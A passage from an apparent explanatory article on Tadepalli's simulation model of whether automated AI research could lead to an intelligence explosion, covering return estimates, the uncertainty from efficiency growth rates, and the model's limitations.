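Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli stresses that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He considers a second result firmer: efficiency was the lower return in 80% of simulations. The capability return had a median of only 2.01 in the simulations, so its margin above 1 is less secure than it would be at 3.45.

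Earlier studies that treat research effort as a single total assume that AI can already do all of it. An explosion then requires only one return to be above 1, and the studies' central estimates of that return range from about 0.8 to 4. Tadepalli's second condition makes an explosion slightly less likely, lowering the share of simulations that produce one from 56% to 49%.

Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together. Tadepalli combines four sources that give widely different rates. The fall in the price of running open models, after allowing for better hardware, implies a growth rate of 1.17 on the logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply only 0.09 if one counts just the gains that don't depend on scale. Used alone, the price data would give an efficiency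 return of 1.36, and Gundlach and colleagues' results would give 0.10. The dispute over scale therefore affects estimates of whether AI progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

The model also counts only the compute used to run AI researchers. It leaves out the compute they would need for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Choosing experiments well, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, could partly relieve this bottleneck, but the model can't show by how much. The model also assumes that some tasks will always require people, so it doesn't cover fully automated research. Its growth rates come from different periods, which makes their ratios less reliable.

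Tadepalli keeps part of the assumption he criticises. Within a single task in his model, one outstanding piece of work is equal to some number of adequate ones. This is reasonable for labelling data, where a hundred careful workers can replace a faster one, but less so for choosing a line of research, which is more like finding the best move against Kasparov. Tadepalli acknowledges that if AI became better than any person at such decisions, this would appear in his model only as an efficiency gain, equivalent to having more ordinary researchers.
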